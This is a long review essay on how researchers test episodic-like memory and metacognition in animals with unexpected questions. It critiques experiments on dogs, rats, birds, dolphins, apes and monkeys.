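Answering by repeating the act has a drawback that the coloured keys did not. Doing something once can make an animal more likely to do it again, even if it does not recall having done it, an effect psychologists call priming. Being primed to peck does not help a pigeon choose between red and green, but a dog primed to lie down can give the correct answer without remembering that it lay down before.

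The trials without a command show that priming alone was not enough to make the dogs repeat their actions. Priming could still have combined with the command. "Repeat!" may have told the dog to do something, and the dog then did whatever came most readily. The meaningless word does not rule this out, because it gave the dog no reason to act. Fugazza and her co-authors say only that their controls make priming less likely, which is fair.

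A small extra test makes this harder to settle. Four of the dogs did something in the living room, walked with the owner to the garden or terrace, and heard "Repeat!" 20 seconds after the act. None of them repeated it. Dogs tested in the original place succeeded 70% of the time. At that rate, all four would fail less than 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

Fugazza and colleagues point out that people also recall events less well away from where they happened, so the dogs' failure might even be a sign of episodic memory. But priming could produce the same result if the primed response is tied to the place, so that seeing the sofa again makes the dog more likely to jump on it. Also, a person who has just walked into the garden can usually still say what they were doing in the living room 20 seconds ago, so a complete failure by all four dogs looks more like priming than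 human recall.

There are also more mundane explanations. A dog that had jumped on the sofa couldn't repeat that in the garden. Or the dogs may not have known which act the owner meant, since the last thing they had done was walk outside. Gentry and Buckner (2024), in *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory*, argue that animals often do badly on tests of recollection because the cues are too poor to pick out one event, and animals have no words for times. A dog can't tell from "Repeat!" how far back to go. This may also be partly why the dogs did worse after an hour, since by then the last thing they had done was lie in a crate.

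Four dogs are too few to choose between these explanations, but a different command might help. Fugazza and her co-authors mention an earlier experiment in which dolphins learned to do something different from what they had just done. If dogs learned a similar command, an owner could give it by surprise after an everyday act. A dog that recalled the act could do something else, while a dog that was only primed would tend to repeat the act and fail.

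### What the dogs know about themselves

The Budapest researchers consider dogs' memory of their own actions to be one form of self-representation. They regard it as far more complex than any form earlier work had shown in dogs, but less than a full concept of self. Earlier, after the 2016 experiment, Fugazza said in the KNAU story that there was no evidence of self-awareness in dogs and that she did not think there was a method for testing it.

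Eötvös Loránd University announced the 2020 results more boldly in *Dogs are aware of what they have just done, new study finds* (2020), which quotes Miklósi as saying that "to some extent, dogs are aware of what they do". The experiment supports this, at least over short delays, if "aware" means only that dogs can use information about what they just did. But most readers will probably take the word to imply consciousness, which the experiment did not test.

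It also isn't clear that the dogs remembered the acts as their own. One test mixed the two commands they had learned. Sometimes the owner demonstrated an act and said "Do it!", sometimes the dog acted and the owner said "Repeat!", and sometimes the dog copied its owner and then had to repeat the copy. The dogs were right 88% of the time. But in every trial the correct answer was the last act by either dog or owner, so a dog could pass by treating both commands as "do the last thing that happened". To show that it could tell its own acts from its owner's, a dog would have to do one thing while its owner did another, and then perform its own act or its owner's depending on the command.

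## Joining two tasks that rats learned separately

Researchers working with rats have tried to separate the event from the question more fully than in the dog studies. Like the Kentucky team with its pigeons, they train each animal on two separate tasks. In one, the rat learns to answer a question. In the other, it does something else, such as looking for food, and the question never follows. Once the rat is good at both, the experimenters start a trial of the second task and, without warning, end it with the question from the first.

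The main advantage of this design is that the animal already knows both parts of the probe trial, and only their combination is new. If the animal fails, it is unlikely to be because it never learned what the question means.

The two tasks still have to share whatever the question asks about (food, a place or a smell), or the question wouldn't make sense. But the more the event resembles the task with the question, the more reason the rat has to treat it as the start of a test. The rat experiments differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

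### Food or no food?

Zhou, Hohmann and Crystal published the first of these rat experiments in 2012, and Crystal describes it in *Animal Models of Episodic Memory*. The rats ran in a radial maze with eight runways, or arms, leading out from a central hub. The experimenters used doors to control which arms a rat could enter. They used three arms for a reporting task and the other five for a foraging task.

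In the reporting task, the rat went into one arm and found either six food pellets or none. Then two more arms opened, one to the left and one to the right. Some rats earned six pellets by turning left if they had just found food and right if they had not. For the others, the correct turns were reversed.

In the foraging task, the experimenters picked three of the five arms at random, and the rat visited these first. Each held one pellet. All five arms then opened, with food only in the two that the rat had not visited. To do well, the rat had to remember where it had been, but it never had to report whether it had found food.

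Each of the ten rats had two probe trials, one with food in the foraging arms and one without. Each probe began with three of the foraging arms, in a combination that could have come up on any foraging day. When the rat came out, it found the left and right reporting arms open instead of the foraging arms.

Crystal reports that the rats answered about as accurately as they did in ordinary reporting trials. According to Zentall, they chose the appropriate arm to a significant degree on both kinds of probe.

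It was important to include both food and no-food probes. A rat might answer from the general knowledge that foraging arms contain food, like the student who knows that Monday is pizza night. That rat would get the food probe right and the no-food probe wrong, as would a rat that always turned towards the "food" side.

However, the two probes have different weaknesses. In the no-food probe, three empty arms in a row would have surprised a hungry rat before the question, because foraging trials had always started with food. As with Maki's pigeons, the rat may have stored the event because it was surprising. Nothing in the food probe was surprising, but a rat that has just eaten may still have the taste in its mouth, the objection that led Sato to ask about levers instead.

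### Switching off part of the hippocampus

A second experiment by the same team helps answer this objection. They implanted thin tubes in the brains of 15 rats to deliver lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to a region of the hippocampus called CA3. The drug temporarily stops nearby cells from working. This should make a rat do worse if it answers from its memory of the event, but have little effect if it answers from a taste or some other lingering sensation.

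For comparison, the team used a question that the rat could prepare for. The rat entered a single arm, found it empty and immediately had to turn left or right, just as in the reporting task. The only change was that the arm was on the opposite side of the maze from the usual one. The unexpected question was the no-food probe from the first experiment, so both trials started with no food and in an unusual place. Each rat had four probe tests, a week apart and in an order that varied between rats, some with lidocaine and others with an inactive fluid.

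Lidocaine made the rats significantly less accurate on the unexpected question but did not affect their answers to the expected one. The inactive fluid did not reduce accuracy.

With lidocaine in the hippocampus, the rats could still run the maze and still knew which turn meant "no food", because they answered the expected question correctly and that required both abilities. So the unexpected question must have required something more, most likely memory of the foraging arms. While foraging, a rat had no reason to choose a turn, but when it expected the question, it could choose one as soon as it found the arm empty and then only had to remember the turn.

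This experiment suggests that rats can remember either a meal or a note about it, and that the two ways of reaching the same answer depend on the brain differently. Sheridan and colleagues similarly argue that if rats could answer both questions without episodic memory, lidocaine should have affected both equally. The result also weakens the objection about taste. An empty mouth feels the same whether or not the rat expects a question, so a rat relying on that feeling should have answered equally well in both cases.

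The experiment is less convincing as evidence that the memory was episodic. The review *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* treats dependence on the hippocampus as a minimum requirement. But rats also need the hippocampus to learn to swim to a hidden platform in the Morris water maze, and researchers don't usually count that learning as episodic memory.

The two questions differed in more than surprise. Before the unexpected question, the rat visited three arms instead of one and was in the middle of a task that required it to keep track of places. A rat whose hippocampus isn't working might lose its bearings or be confused by the sudden change of task. It would then guess, and its answers would look the same as if it had forgotten. To check this, researchers could let the rat visit three foraging arms, then send it into the usual reporting arm and ask about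 that arm. If lidocaine didn't affect this answer, confusion would be a much less likely explanation.

### Which lever did the rat press?

Sato trained 21 rats in a box with two levers that slid in and out of the wall. In the reporting task, one lever came out, and the rat pressed it until it slid back. Five seconds later both levers came out, one with a red light on its tip and the other with a green light. Some rats had to press the red lever if they had first pressed on the left, and the green lever if on the right. The colours changed sides between trials, so a rat could not succeed by staying where it was.

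In the other task, a high or low tone signaled whether to press the lever that kept moving in and out or the one that stayed still. Either lever could be on the left, so the rat had to choose by movement rather than side. The rats needed about 140 daily sessions to learn both tasks, and three never reached the required 80% correct on both.

On probe trials, the coloured lights appeared two seconds after the rat responded correctly to the tone. Over the next ten seconds, about 65% of the rats' presses were on the lever that matched the side they had just pressed, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

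A rat still standing at the lever might have used the colour in front of it as a signal to stay or move away. To prevent this, Sato repeated the test with eight rats and drew them to the food cup before the question, using either a food pellet or just the click that normally came with one. They still chose the matching lever for 62% of their presses. The trip to the cup also makes it less likely that they relied on posture, which was hard to rule out with the pigeons.

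Sato then damaged the retrosplenial cortex in some of the rats. This brain area is connected to the hippocampus, and studies of people suggest it plays a part in episodic memory. These rats no longer preferred the matching lever, but they still got more than 80% correct on both tasks they had learned. Control rats that had the surgery without the damage kept their preference.

This looks like the lidocaine result again, with a different brain area and task. It is better evidence in one respect, because the damage can't just have made the rats worse at remembering sides. The expected and unexpected questions were both about which side the rat had pressed, and the rat had to wait longer before the expected one.

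The main weakness is that the rats may have come to expect the probes. Each test session included eight probes, about 19 ordinary trials apart, and the 65% is an average over all of them. A rat could have learned that the coloured lights sometimes follow the tones. The two tasks also alternated every 20 trials or so, and a rat that had just spent 20 trials remembering sides might have kept remembering them when the tones came back. Sato checked this second possibility and found that the preference was no stronger soon after a switch than later on, though he accepts that this doesn't completely exclude it.

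### Scented lids in the maze

Sheridan and colleagues, who work in Crystal's laboratory at Indiana University, went back to asking rats only once. Their question was also harder, because the rat had to pick out a smell by its position in a series.

The rats first learned to do this in a round arena. A food pellet lay under a plastic lid with a smell such as cinnamon, wasabi or root beer. The rat pushed the lid aside, left the arena and returned to find a lid with a different smell. After 4 to 11 smells, the rat went to a square black arena, where it could choose between two of those smells. If it chose the smell that had been third from last, it got chocolate. There was as much chocolate under the wrong lid, but a metal grate kept the rat from reaching it, so the rat couldn't find the right lid by sniffing for chocolate.

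The length of the list was unpredictable, so the rat could not know which smell was third-last until the list ended. The nine rats that went on to the surprise test needed about 60 sessions to learn the task and eventually got it right 87% of the time.

The rats might have learned to pick a smell of a certain age and ignored its position. Crystal's *Mental time travel in the rat* describes how his laboratory tested for this in an earlier version of the experiment. Rats had to find the second-last smell in one arena and the fourth-last in another. When the experimenters doubled the time between smells and made sure that the wrong smell was as old as the right one normally was, the rats still chose by position.

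In a separate task, the nine rats learned to forage in a radial maze much like the one from 2012. They visited four arms, and then all eight opened, with food only in the four they had not visited. Lids covered the food here too, but these lids had no scent. No rat did both tasks on the same day.

On the day of the test, the four open arms had scented lids for the first time. The scents did not help the rats find food, because every open arm held food. After visiting all four, each rat went straight to the black arena, where it had to choose between two of those scents. All nine rats chose the third-last scent.

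They did not necessarily do better than in training, since nine rats that are each right 87% of the time will all be right about 28% of the time. But the result is hard to explain by simple rules. In training, the wrong smell was usually the older of the two, because most of a long list comes before the third-last item, so a rat could have done fairly well by choosing the more recent smell. In the maze there were only four smells, and two of the three possible wrong answers came after the right one, so this rule would usually have failed. The opposite rule, choosing the older smell, would have worked two times out of three, so all nine rats would have been right less than 3% of the time.

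Eight of the rats later took the test again, this time with 15 minutes in a cage between the maze and the question, and all eight answered correctly. Pigeons and Sato's rats had to remember for only a few seconds. According to the *Toolbox* review, short-term memory lasts for tens of seconds at most, so it is no longer a plausible explanation, and neither are posture and leftover tastes. However, these rats had faced the same surprise once before, about 100 sessions earlier, and had since practised both tasks with delays.

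Six other rats started the training but never took the surprise test, because they had only just learned the list task when the others were finishing. The perfect scores therefore come from the faster learners. This does little to weaken the evidence that some rats can pass the test, but it leaves open how many can.

### Did the rats treat the maze as another list?

In the list task, a question about the smells had followed every series of scented lids. Through stimulus generalisation, the rats may have started memorising smells when they met the first scented lid in the maze. If so, the question would have surprised them, but they would not have stored the smells incidentally. Crystal had raised the same doubt about the 2016 study of dogs.

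The schedule makes the doubt more serious. To make sure the rats were performing well before the test, the researchers gave them six days of lists, two days of foraging and then four more days of lists. The rats therefore met the scented lids in the maze after four straight days of tests on scented lids.

The main defence is a control experiment with seven of the rats. Each rat went through one list of smells in the round arena, then a second list in a triangular grey arena that it had never seen. In the black arena, it had to choose between the third-last smell of the first list and the third-last smell of the second. Sheridan and colleagues reasoned that a rat that memorises any series of smells for an upcoming test would choose the smell from the second list, since that was the third-last one it had met. All seven rats chose the smell from the first list.

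The team concludes that training did not carry over to the new arena, so it probably did not carry over to the maze either. The control was demanding in some ways. Training should have carried over more easily between the two arenas, because they were more alike than the round arena and the maze. The rats had also already faced surprise questions about smells from outside the round arena.

But a rat could remember the smells without working out which of them a question is about. Until then, list training had always paired the black arena with the round one. A rat could have memorised both lists and assumed that it had to find the third-last smell from the round arena, as usual. It would then have chosen from the first list, as these rats did.

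Sheridan and colleagues make much the same suggestion when they explain why these rats could still answer after the maze. They propose that the rats took the black arena to mean "which smell was third-last in the round arena?" In the control, one of the two smells answered that question, so the rats chose it. After the maze, neither smell came from the round arena, so the rats settled for the better of the two answers. The team adds that the rats may well have stored the second list incidentally in the control.

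This explanation is plausible, but it undermines the control. If the rats could have stored the second list without showing it, no one can tell from their choices whether they stored it on purpose, incidentally or not at all. The control shows that rats keep lists from different places separate, but they may still have been memorising smells in the maze.

The team also acknowledges some practical problems. The familiar arena always came first because there were too few rats to try both orders. The strange surroundings may have distracted the rats from the smells in the second list.

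Sheridan and colleagues suggest a more direct solution for future work, which is to use scented lids in the maze throughout the foraging training and never ask about them. The rats would learn that smells in the maze don't matter, just as the dogs learned that demonstrations led to lying down. The rats in the 2012 experiment had a similar advantage, since they had often found food in the foraging arms without having to report it. But food always matters to a hungry rat, while the scents did not. Sato's rats came closest to having both advantages, because the side of the lever was irrelevant in the tone task and they had done thousands of tone trials without being asked about it. Unfortunately, Sato then asked them many times.

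### Smells the rats had never met

The maze test used the same collection of 67 smells as the list training, so a familiar smell might have prompted the rats to start memorising. Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal therefore repeated the test with 23 new smells, including blue cheese, soy sauce and paprika (*Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat*, 2024). Seven rats from the earlier experiment again foraged once each among scented lids, and all seven chose correctly when they then had to pick the third-last smell.

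The three researchers argue that this result rules out generalisation, because rats relying on it would have had to guess. That conclusion seems too strong, since the rats had practised with dozens of smells in constantly changing lists and had probably learned to memorise whatever was on the lids. The result does rule out the narrower idea that the rats had to recognise particular smells before they would start memorising.

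Most of these rats had also taken two earlier tests of this kind, on average about eight months before. The researchers doubt that the rats could have learned much from two tests so long ago, given how slowly rats learn the list task. This is reasonable, but a group of rats that had never taken the test would have been better.

Even if the rats memorised the smells on purpose, they still had to remember the order of four smells they had found at the ends of four different runways. That would be impressive, but it would be evidence of memory for sequences, not of incidental encoding.

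### What heavily trained rats can show

The list task also helps explain the lidocaine result. Crystal describes an experiment in which his laboratory temporarily suppressed neurons in the hippocampus of rats doing the task. The rats became worse at picking the right item from a list, although they could still tell new smells from old ones. They got worse even though they knew a question was coming, whereas in the 2012 experiment lidocaine had not impaired the answer to an expected question.

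The difference is probably that the 2012 rats could decide on their answer straight away. A rat that finds an empty arm already knows which way to turn, whereas one that smells cinnamon can't know whether cinnamon will be the right answer until the list ends. Whether a test depends on the hippocampus may therefore depend on whether the animal can settle its answer in advance. Surprise prevents this, but an expected test can also require the rat to recall what happened if the experimenters make planning difficult enough.

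Trained tests of this kind can examine a memory in much more detail than a single surprise question. One experiment in Crystal's review tested whether rats remember where they encountered a smell. For example, a rat might encounter strawberry in one arena, then strawberry followed by blueberry in a second arena, and then return to the first. To get food there, it had to choose blueberry, the smell that was new to that arena. A rat that just avoided the most recent smell would have chosen strawberry. The rats chose correctly about 80% of the time on their first attempts at each new arrangement, before they could learn the answer from being rewarded with food.

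In the most elaborate of these experiments, published in January 2026, Siyan Xiong, Crystal and their colleagues combined memory for order with memory for place (Indiana University, *What do rats remember?*, 2026). They used two arenas for lists of smells and two more for questions, and the rats learned which question arena went with which list arena. In each question arena, the rats had to find the third-to-last smell from the matching list.

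The rats succeeded in five increasingly difficult experiments. In the first, they went through both lists before answering any question. In the second, they had to choose between the third-last smells of the two lists. In the third, the researchers put the same two smells in both lists, so the right answer in one question arena was wrong in the other. In the fourth, the rats moved back and forth between the arenas and got each list in pieces. The fifth added a 30-minute break before the lists continued.

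The third experiment is especially useful because the rat had to connect the smell, its position and the arena. Remembering the smells wasn't enough, and neither was remembering that one of them had been third-last somewhere. The single choice after the maze test didn't require this connection, because a rat could have known which smell was third-last without remembering that the smell had been in the maze.

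The second experiment also bears on the earlier control, because in both the rats chose between the third-last smells from two different places. The 2026 rats used the question arena to work out which list to answer about. They had been taught to do this, but it makes it more plausible that the rats in the control were doing the same. If so, their choices are weak evidence about whether they had memorised the second list.

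None of the five experiments was an unexpected-question test. By the time the rats reached the hardest version, they had learned that the smells, their order and the arenas all mattered, so they could have paid attention to all three on purpose. The 2026 study therefore can't show what rats remember when they have no reason to memorize it. The scented maze was meant to test this, but it gave only one answer per rat at each delay, too little to show whether a rat remembered the place along with the smell. One could combine the two methods by training rats on the question arenas and then asking them, just once, about smells they had met while foraging in two different mazes.

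## Testing after a single exposure without teaching a question

Sato's rats needed about 140 daily sessions before researchers could give them an unexpected question, and it is always somewhat uncertain what else trained animals learned during training. Some researchers therefore don't teach a question. They give the animal one experience, remove the animal for a while, then bring it back and treat its first free choice, or the direction of its gaze, as the answer.

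This method only works if remembering a detail helps the animal get something it already wants, such as food. But the detail must also seem irrelevant at first, or the encoding won't be incidental. These requirements are hard to meet together because animals tend to notice whatever leads to the things they want.

### Food left behind

In *Incidental memory in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (2012), Fujita, Morisaki and colleagues tested pet dogs that had no training for the task. Each dog's owner led it on a leash to four open containers, each holding a small piece of food. The owner let the dog eat from two containers and held it back from the other two. Then the owner and dog went for a walk. The owner took all their belongings, and the experimenter said "Bye-bye" to the dog, so that it would not expect to return.

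They came back 12 to 18 minutes later. The experimenter had swapped the containers for identical empty ones, and the owner let the dog off the leash. Eleven of the 12 dogs went first to a container from which they had not eaten, while half would be expected to do so by chance. A dog that was only drawn to places where it had eaten would have gone first to a container from which it had eaten.

In a second experiment with 39 new dogs, only two of the four containers held food, and each dog could eat from one of them. The third held an uninteresting object, such as a stone, and the fourth was empty. Twenty dogs went first to the uneaten food, about twice as many as expected by chance. However, the results differed between the dogs tested in Kyoto and those tested in Berlin. Of the 18 Kyoto dogs, ten went first to the uneaten food and only one to the container it had eaten from. Of the 21 Berlin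 dogs, ten went first to the uneaten food and nine to the container they had eaten from.

The Berlin dogs seem to have remembered where they had seen food, but not which piece they had eaten. Fujita's team suspects that German owners train their dogs more strictly, and that these dogs took being held back to mean that the food was forbidden. That's possible, though the team's only evidence is a casual impression of German owners. The test can't distinguish a dog that forgot from one that remembered and obeyed.

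The team also admits that it did not clean the floor between the two visits, so smells may have remained. This is a minor worry because most dogs went straight to a container without visibly sniffing around.

A bigger problem is that the uneaten food mattered to the dogs. A dog just pulled away from a biscuit has good reason to remember where the biscuit is, even if it doesn't expect to come back. So although the test was a surprise, the encoding was hardly incidental. As with the scrub jays, the dog may also have known where food remained without recalling the visit.

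Search habits could also help a dog pass the test. Many foraging animals avoid places they have already emptied, and pets may have learned at home to go back for food that someone kept from them. Fujita and colleagues answer that a dog with the first habit must still remember which places it emptied. *Phylogeny and ontogeny of mental time*, a 2020 review by Hirata, Betsuyaku and colleagues, including Fujita, makes a similar reply about the second. Both replies are right that the dog must have kept some information from its one visit, but it could have kept that information as a fact about the bowls rather than as a memory of the visit.

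*Use of incidentally encoded memory from a single experience in cats* (Takagi, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2017) repeated the procedure with untrained cats and a 15-minute delay. In the first experiment, the cats' first choices were random, but they spent longer exploring the containers they had not eaten from. In the second, they also went first to the uneaten food more often than chance. The cat results are open to the same objections as the dog results, and are a little weaker because a researcher who looks at both first choices and exploration time has two chances to find an effect.

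### When the place no longer helps

If the food stays in one place, an animal can succeed just by going back there. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* describes apes that failed the memory test but still found rewards by associating them with locations. Experimenters can rule this out by moving everything before the animal returns.

Davies, Keuneke and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic-like memory in wild free-living blue tits and great tits*, tested birds with and without this change. The birds lived in a wood in Cambridgeshire and wore electronic tags that the feeders could read. They needed no training because they already used bird feeders. The researchers put up three feeders with visible food in only one, then took them down after half an hour. An hour later, they put the feeders back, empty and locked, with their windows covered. They counted only each bird's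 first choice, which would be right a third of the time by chance.

In the "where" test, the feeders looked alike and stood in the same positions as before. The birds chose the food's earlier position significantly more often than chance. The team calls the position incidental because the birds could see the food and didn't need to memorise anything to eat it. But a wild bird will soon need another meal, and where it found the last one is probably among the most useful things it can remember. An attraction to that place would explain the whole result.

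The "which" test is more informative. Each feeder's cover had its own colour or pattern, and the team changed the layout from a line to a triangle, or vice versa, before the birds returned. Young birds chose the right cover more often than expected by chance, but adults did not. Only 30 birds took part, and the team can only speculate about why age mattered.

Some of the adults may have taken part in another experiment in the same wood the winter before. In that experiment, a feeder's position predicted food but its appearance did not, so these adults may have already been trained to ignore appearance.

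The earlier experiment was a what-where-when test and shouldn't count as evidence about unexpected questions. Each bird could get sunflower seeds, its favourite, for two hours after its first visit of the day, and only peanuts after that. Nineteen of 77 birds learned this, in 16 to 42 training trials. When the feeders appeared in new places, the birds chose peanuts more often after the two hours were up. The team accepts that the birds could have planned for this test.

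*Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory* (Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton, 2024) describes a more tightly controlled laboratory version of the "which" test with seven hand-reared Eurasian jays, which are related to scrub jays. An experimenter put a mealworm under one of four identical red cups while the jay watched, and the jay then pulled a string to tip over a cup. All seven chose correctly on at least eight of ten trials in their first session.

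The experimenter then used cups with different marks, such as a coloured shape on the front. In each test, the experimenter put five worms under one cup, and the jay spent ten minutes outside. Meanwhile, the experimenter removed the worms, moved the cups to another part of the compartment and shuffled them, so the jay could identify the right cup only by its mark. Each jay had one test with each of three kinds of mark, except for one bird that missed a test. The jays chose the right cup significantly more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

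The jays could not have done this by returning to a familiar place, and the experimenter had not baited any mark more often than the others during practice. But the marks had some relevance to the task. Before each test, the jay had five to ten practice trials with the marked cups, and in each one it saw a worm go under one of them. The researchers acknowledge that the birds expected to search for the worm. So a jay was already trying to remember which cup held the food. Someone who watches a friend hide a key under one of four flowerpots may plan to remember only the pot's position, but will probably also notice its color.

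The team tried to address this with a control. After the main tests, the experimenter hid a worm under a marked cup, then quickly rearranged the cups behind a screen. The jay got the worm only if it followed the mark. Over five trials, the jays kept choosing by position and did not follow the mark significantly more often than chance. The researchers take this to suggest that the jays had not been deliberately memorizing the marks.

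The control shows only that jays prefer position to the mark when they can use both, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. In the main test the old positions were gone, so a jay that had deliberately stored both in memory could have used the mark.

Crystal was more impressed with this experiment than with the 2016 study of dogs. CTV News' *Some birds may use mental time travel, study finds* quotes him calling it "strong evidence for episodic memory in Eurasian jays". The evidence that the birds remembered the marks is good, but a jay could have succeeded by learning from a single exposure that food goes with the blue card.

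### A place or a person

In *Episodic-like memory in common bottlenose dolphins*, Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues (2022) used a detail that was easier to separate from the search for food. They tested eight dolphins at a marine park in Italy. The dolphins already fetched objects from the water on command. They then learned to fetch a ball from one of two people, swimming up to whoever held it and raising their heads to ask for it. The people and their positions changed from trial to trial, so the dolphins only had to look for the ball. Each dolphin had to get eight of ten trials right before the test.

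On the test day, each dolphin fetched the ball as usual. After a ten-minute break, it got the same command again but could not see a ball. In the "where" test, the two people had swapped places, and all eight dolphins went to the place where they had received the ball. In the "who" test, both people had moved to the other side of the pool. Seven dolphins went to the person who had given them the ball, and the eighth made no choice.

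Each dolphin took each test once, in varying order and at least two days apart. The researchers acknowledge that the second test may have been less of a surprise. But counting only each dolphin's first test still leaves at least seven choices, all correct, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The "where" result has the same weakness as the result for the tits, because a dolphin might go back to where it last got the ball. The markers for both places stayed in view during the break, so the right place was no more familiar than the wrong one, but it was still the only one associated with a reward.

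The "who" result is much better evidence. Returning to the old place would not have helped the dolphin, and going to the person it had dealt with most recently would have led it to the wrong one, because the other person had thrown it a different toy to fetch during the break. The giver's identity had also been useless throughout training. Of the details in these untaught tests, it is probably the closest to irrelevant, although a dolphin in a marine park may well be interested in anyone who hands out toys.

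The main weakness is the limited protection against cues. The person giving the command pointed midway between the two options, but the published procedure describes no step to keep that person, or the two people waiting by the pool, from knowing which choice was right. Someone who had not seen the first part could have given the command instead.

The dolphins had also been performing on command for most of their lives. Davies and Clayton think this probably helped the dolphins use their memory so flexibly. Nobody had taught them to answer questions about the past, but they had years of practice at working out what people wanted.

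### Looking instead of choosing

An animal's gaze can serve as an answer even when the animal gains nothing by looking. In *Great apes make anticipatory looks based on long-term memory of single events*, Kano and Hirata (2015) showed a half-minute film to six bonobos and six chimpanzees. In the film, someone in a King Kong suit burst out of one of two identical doors and attacked a person. The apes saw the film again 24 hours later while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They needed no training, and they could drink juice or eat fruit regardless of where they looked.

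Nine of the 12 apes looked at one of the doors in the three seconds before King Kong appeared, and the researchers analysed only these nine. Their gaze had shifted towards the correct door since the first day.

An ape might have looked at that door because the place frightened it, not because it expected something to happen there. The second film helps address this possibility. In it, a person fought back against King Kong with one of two weapons, a red hammer or a yellow sword. On the second day, the researchers showed a version with the weapons' positions switched. Just before the person reached for a weapon, the apes' gaze shifted towards the one about to be used, even though it was now in the other weapon's place. They showed no such preference over the film as a whole, so they probably weren't looking at the weapon just because they liked it.

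The apes had no task and no reason to expect to see the first film again, although they had already watched one film twice by the time they saw the second. But the door and the weapon were central to scenes that the researchers designed to be alarming, and people remember shocking events unusually well. The film also contained reminders, such as warning lights that flashed above the doors before King Kong came out.

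Kano and Hirata interpret the looks cautiously. In humans, similar eye movements depend on the hippocampus and are missing in people with amnesia, which suggests that the movements reflect more than a simple habit. But people can make them without being aware of remembering anything.

The method is easy to use with other species, including human infants. Nakano and Kitazawa (2017), in *Development of long-term event memory in preverbal infants*, showed infants the same films. On the second day, 18- and 24-month-olds looked ahead to the correct door, but 6- and 12-month-olds did not. Only the 24-month-olds favoured the correct weapon.

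### Taught and untaught questions

Animals in the untaught tests generally had much less training and had to remember for longer:

| Test | Training beforehand | Time to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons: did you just peck? | about 24 sessions | almost none |
| Rats: which lever? | about 140 sessions | 2 seconds |
| Rats: which smell was third-last? | about 60 sessions | moments, later 15 minutes |
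| Jays: which mark? | one session, then 5 to 10 trials before each test | 10 minutes |
| Dolphins: which place or person? | practice in asking for a ball | 10 minutes |
| Dogs: where is the uneaten food? | none | 12 to 18 minutes |
| Tits: where, or which cover? | none | 1 hour |
| Apes: which door or weapon? | none | 24 hours |

The difference in training matters because expecting a question changes what an animal remembers. The *Toolbox* review cites research in which both children and great apes did better when they knew the information might be useful later. According to *Awareness of the future*, dolphins told to expect a delay could repeat an action up to 16 hours later. These results strengthen the earlier doubts about the dogs in the 2016 study.

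A taught question, however, can be about almost anything. A rat has no natural use for the third-last smell in a maze, but one that has learned the question can pick it out. Without a taught question, researchers can ask only about details that lead to something the animal cares about, such as food, danger or a mate. Hirata and colleagues mention male voles that found a pregnant female on a single visit and returned to the same place at about the time she would be ready to mate again. But a dog searching for food won't show whether it has just lain down or jumped on the sofa. Questions about an animal's own acts nearly always need a reporting response.

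Failures are also harder to interpret in an untaught test. The animal may have forgotten the food, or it may not want it enough to look for it. Hirata and colleagues report that their laboratory tried a version of the container test with degus, small South American rodents. A false bottom kept each degu from reaching one of two portions of food. Five minutes later, the degus showed no preference for the place with the uneaten portion. Yet degus had passed a different test of memory for what they had found and where. They may have remembered the uneaten food but not gone back for it because they hadn't been able to reach it before.

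An animal that hasn't been taught the question still brings past experience to the test, and the experimenter has no record of it. Sato could count how often his rats had practised each task, but no one knows how often a ten-year-old dog has gone back for food after its owner stopped watching.

The dolphin experiment suggests a compromise, which is to teach subjects how to answer without giving them practice at remembering. The researchers taught the dolphins a command they could follow using present information, then gave it once when the dolphins could answer only from memory.

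## Using surprise probes to test what animals know about themselves

A rat can pick the right smell from a list without having any idea how good its memory is. Most people, when asked for the capital of Mongolia, can tell whether they know it before they come up with the name. Psychologists call this ability to monitor one's own memory and thinking metacognition. To test for it in an animal, researchers have to ask the animal whether it remembers something.

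*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) uses human examples to illustrate two ways of answering a question about one's own knowledge. A psychologist asked whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book must search her memory. If a friend asks whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, she can say yes because she is an expert, and the friend could have predicted this just as well. Only the first answer depends on information that an onlooker lacks. It is difficult to show that animals aren't answering in the second way.

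### Letting an animal decline a test

Animals can't say "I don't know", so experimenters let them decline a memory test. A right answer on the test earns a good reward and a wrong one earns nothing, while declining earns a smaller reward that is certain. If the animal can tell when it has forgotten, it should decline those tests. It should then be more accurate on the tests it chooses to take than on tests it can't decline. An animal that declined at random would be equally accurate on both.

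In 1995, a dolphin became the first animal to get such an option, though its test was about hearing. It had to press one paddle after a tone of 2,100 hertz and another after any lower tone. A third paddle let it swap the trial for an easy one. The dolphin mostly used the third paddle after tones close to 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to tell apart.

Hampton points out that the dolphin could have pressed the third paddle on hard trials without noticing any uncertainty. The hard tones were always in the same range, so it could have learned that tones in that range seldom led to a reward. It also wavered on hard trials, and could have learned to press the third paddle whenever it wavered. Or it may have pressed that paddle simply because it wasn't strongly drawn to either of the other two, which Hampton calls response competition.

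Hampton designed his 2001 experiment with two rhesus monkeys to exclude these explanations. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, had to find it among four pictures. Hampton lengthened the delay until the monkeys sometimes remembered and sometimes forgot. After the delay, but before the four pictures appeared, the monkey chose between two icons. One started the test, which could earn it a favourite food. The other guaranteed a less attractive food. On a third of the trials, the monkey had to take the test.

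The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they had chosen to take. They chose before the four pictures appeared, so they could not hesitate between the pictures or be torn between touching a picture and touching an icon. Hampton also used new pictures every day, so the monkeys could not have learned which ones to avoid.

### Testing with nothing to remember

This still left some outward cues. A noise, an itch or grooming during the delay might make a monkey forget the picture, and the monkey could learn that it does badly on tests after such distractions. It might also learn to decline when it felt drowsy. In either case, it would decline the right tests without checking its memory.

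Hampton therefore included rare probe trials in which no picture appeared before the usual delay and the usual choice to take or decline the test. On an ordinary trial, an experimenter can only guess whether the monkey has forgotten the picture, but on these probes there was nothing to remember. Noises and itches should have been no more common than on ordinary trials, so a monkey that relied on them would have declined about as often. Instead, the monkeys declined nearly all of the probe tests.

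The surprise here differs from the one in the earlier experiments, because the monkeys knew the choice between the icons was coming and only the missing picture was new. The probe still has to be rare, or failed guesses could teach a monkey to decline whenever no picture has appeared.

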